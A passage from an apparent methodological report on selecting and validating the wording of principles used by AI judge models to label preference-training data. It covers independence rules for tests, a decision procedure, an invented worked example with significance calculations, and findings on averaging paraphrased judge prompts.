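| The drafter's opinion of the texts | The drafter's | No |
| Agreement with the choices used in the search | The one from the search | No |
| Consistency among the same judges | The rewritten one | No |
| Verdicts from new people on new cases | None | Yes |

An admissible test may need different data, different people and a different model, because changing only one can leave a link through another. He et al., for example, tested their rewritten rules on new conversations but used the same model as interpreter.

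The judge that will label the training data is a special case because the wording affects training only through that judge, so the verdicts under test have to come from it. The rule applies to the standard against which the developer compares those verdicts. Consistency cannot serve as the final test because it has no such outside standard.

A random split of the raters removes only the effect of luck. If raters like long answers, both halves will like them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that measurements can agree because they share a bias. The raters in the final test should therefore differ from the earlier ones in ways that might matter, for example by working under new instructions that allow them to answer "tie".

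#### Why a contaminated score can still be useful

The rule is for testing methods and doesn't determine which ones to discard. The main finding of Provenzano is that correcting for the shared error often made the ranking of proxies worse. In a simplified example, proxy A has a true score of 1.0 and proxy B has 0.8. Shared error adds 1.0 to A and 0.4 to B, so the observed scores are 2.0 and 1.2. Subtracting the error gives the right values but shrinks the gap from 0.8 to 0.2. The random noise stays the same, so the company needs 16 times as many experiments to rank the two equally reliably.

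This worked because the shared error usually favoured the better proxy in the Zalando data, where its rank correlation with the independent measure of quality was 0.65. Developers can't assume the same for wordings, because if judges and raters share a taste for padding, the shared error would favour worse wordings. But if human verdicts are scarce, developers can reasonably use contaminated scores, which are easier to get, to draw up a shortlist and save the independent verdicts for the final comparison. They can also follow Provenzano in publishing the circular results beside the independent one, so that readers can see how much the conclusion depends on which result they use.

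### A decision procedure

These ideas, together with the earlier findings about luck and equivalence, suggest the following order of work:

1. State the target in one sentence, and record the intended verdicts on a set of hard cases before running any model.
2. Write down the criteria, their weights, and what will happen in a tie.
3. Drop any wording that people read differently from the stated target on the hard cases.
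4. Score the remaining wordings on criteria that satisfy the independence rule.
5. Compare the finalists again on data that nobody has used.
6. Read the cases in which the finalists lead to different results.

The weights are chosen before scoring because a developer who has seen the scores can nearly always find weights that make a favourite win. No set of weights is neutral, but weights chosen beforehand at least reflect a view of the target rather than of the candidates. Some requirements work better as minimums than as weighted criteria. If a wording leads the judge to prefer an answer that praises torture, no gain on another criterion should make up for it.

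If the cases in the last step reveal a problem, the developer can still reject the winner or improve it.

### An example with invented scores

In this example, the wordings and all the numbers are invented. A developer wants an assistant that explains torture factually without making it seem acceptable, and has decided that it need not condemn torture each time. The principle begins "Choose the response that..." and has three possible endings:

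- A, by a drafter: "does less to endorse torture"
- B, from a search for agreement with raters: "gives torture less support"
- C, from rewriting until a panel of judges agreed: "is less likely to promote torture"

New readers apply each of the three wordings to the two descriptions of the rack and call the pair a tie every time, as the developer intended. The wording "Is less approving of torture" would have failed this check, because a condemnation is less approving than a neutral description.

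The developer has chosen two criteria. One is agreement with new raters on 1,000 new pairs of answers about violence and cruelty, where either verdict counts as correct if the raters call a tie. The other is the share of acceptable answers from models trained on each wording, with five models per wording and human raters who don't know which wording produced an answer. Because the target concerns the assistant's behaviour, the second criterion counts double:

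combined score = (agreement + 2 × acceptable answers) / 3

| Wording | Agreement with people | Acceptable answers | Combined score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 74% | 88% | 83.3 |
| B | 78% | 85% | 82.7 |
| C | 73% | 84% | 80.3 |

C trails on both criteria, so it can't win under any weights. The criteria conflict on A and B. B leads by 4 points on agreement and A leads by 3 points on behaviour, so A wins only if behaviour counts more than 4/3 times as much as agreement. With equal weights, B would have won by half a point.

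The developer also has to check whether A's lead could be luck. Suppose that on 15 percent of the pairs only one of the two wordings leads to a correct verdict, and that the scores of models trained on the same wording have a standard deviation of 2 points. The standard errors of the two differences are then:

agreement: √(0.15 / 1,000) ≈ 1.22 points

acceptable answers: 2 × √(2 / 5) ≈ 1.26 points

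Each lead is more than twice its standard error, so neither is likely to be chance. But A's combined lead is only 0.67 points, and its standard error is:

√(1.22² + (2 × 1.26)²) / 3 ≈ 0.93 points

Each wording is clearly ahead on one criterion, but neither is clearly ahead overall, so the developer collects 3,000 new pairs and trains ten new models on each wording. B's lead on agreement falls to 2 points, while A's lead on behaviour stays at 3. A is now ahead by 1.33 points overall with a standard error of 0.64, a difference that is just significant at the usual 5 percent level.

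Finally, the developer reads some of the 450 new pairs on which only one wording led to a correct verdict. B was right on 255 of them and A on 195. Many of A's mistakes involve fiction, because the judge treats a villain's speech in favour of torture as an endorsement. The developer adopts A for now and drafts a version that ends "does less to endorse torture in its own voice". The new version may well be better, but the developer can't test it on the pairs used to write it.

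### Using several wordings at once

If the new data had left A and B tied, the developer could have kept both. It could have drawn one of them at random for each comparison, as Bai and colleagues did with their sixteen principles, or run the judge with both wordings on each comparison and averaged the two probabilities.

If five wordings give response A probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, averaging them produces a label of 0.7. Sampling one wording at random produces a label that is also 0.7 on average, so the expected effect on training is the same under cross-entropy, the usual loss function for preference models. Sampling adds some noise to individual labels but needs only a fifth as many verdicts. For the 182,831 comparisons in the 2022 training run, averaging over five wordings would have taken more than 900,000 verdicts.

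#### Evidence from the Prompt Lottery study

In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) measured how much averaging helps. They took judge prompts from published evaluations, had a model write four paraphrases of each, and had people check that the task hadn't changed. They then ran all the versions with five judge models on 12 datasets.

The verdicts depended heavily on the version. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Repeating an identical prompt gave 0.89. Across paraphrases, the average in their table of results is 0.40, though their text gives 0.24. No version was consistently best. Three datasets had public human scores, and the correlations with those scores were:

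| Dataset | Original prompt | Best single prompt | Average of five | Clear consensus only | Consensus, or else average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Upheld | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Topical-Chat | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| LLM-Arena | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

Averaging all five prompts improved the correlation by 0.05 to 0.12, while picking the best one improved it by at most 0.02.

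The column for clear consensus looks better still, but it includes only cases in which more than half of the prompts gave the same score. On tasks with more than two possible scores, 41 percent of cases had no such majority. Using the majority score where there was one and the average elsewhere beat plain averaging on only one of the three datasets. A developer who has to label every comparison should probably average the scores.

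Some of the gain may come from asking five times rather than from varying the wording. Subasic and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare their method with five runs of one prompt. At the near-zero temperature they used, those runs would be almost identical, so averaging them could add little. But at a temperature of 0.7, agreement between repeated runs fell to 0.39, so averaging them might help about as much as averaging over paraphrases.

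The benefit may also be smaller for training labels. On yes-or-no questions, the original prompt matched the consensus in 94.7 percent of cases. If choosing between two responses works similarly, averaging would change the winner in about one comparison in twenty, though it could still make the graded labels more accurate.

Subasic and colleagues cut the number of verdicts per case from five to about two by training a small classifier to predict when the first verdict would match the consensus. The judge ran the other prompts only when the classifier predicted a mismatch. This approach recovered 86 percent of the full method's decisions.

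#### What averaging cannot fix

Paraphrases that go to the same judge share its misunderstandings. If each wording's error has variance *v*, and the errors of any two wordings have correlation *r*, then the average over *m* wordings has an error variance of:

*v* × (*r* + (1 − *r*) / *m*)

With a correlation of 0.5, five wordings remove 40 percent of the variance, and even a thousand would remove only about half.

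Averaging also makes sense only for wordings that have passed the equivalence check. Otherwise the result depends on how many wordings of each meaning are included. For example, four wordings that demand condemnation and one that bans endorsement average out to a fairly strong demand for condemnation. And when a label looks wrong, someone has to inspect all five wordings to find out why.

Averaging is easier to justify for the rubric that scores the trained models. Subasic and colleagues used paraphrased rubrics to rank four models. On one set of factual questions, models changed places in 43 percent of the comparisons between rubrics, while on one set of everyday dialogues the ranking never changed. A developer who compares training runs with a single rubric could therefore pick the wrong principle because of the rubric's wording. A test set is much smaller than a training set, so scoring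 it with five rubrics takes relatively little compute.

### Breaking a tie

Some developers need a single text, for example because they publish their constitution and want the public to understand it. If the criteria do not separate two wordings, these developers can choose the one that is shorter and easier to audit.

The reason to prefer a shorter principle is that people can check it faster and are more likely to notice when someone has changed it. Brevity may not help the judge model. Subasic and colleagues looked for prompt features that made different judge models agree and found no detectable effect of length.

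A wording is easy to audit if an outsider can read an answer and tell whether it complies. "Does less to endorse torture" is easier to audit than "is less likely to promote torture", because readers can look for an endorsement in the text without having to guess how an audience will react. If one of the tied wordings is already in use, that is another reason to keep it, since the developer has seen how it works alongside the other principles.
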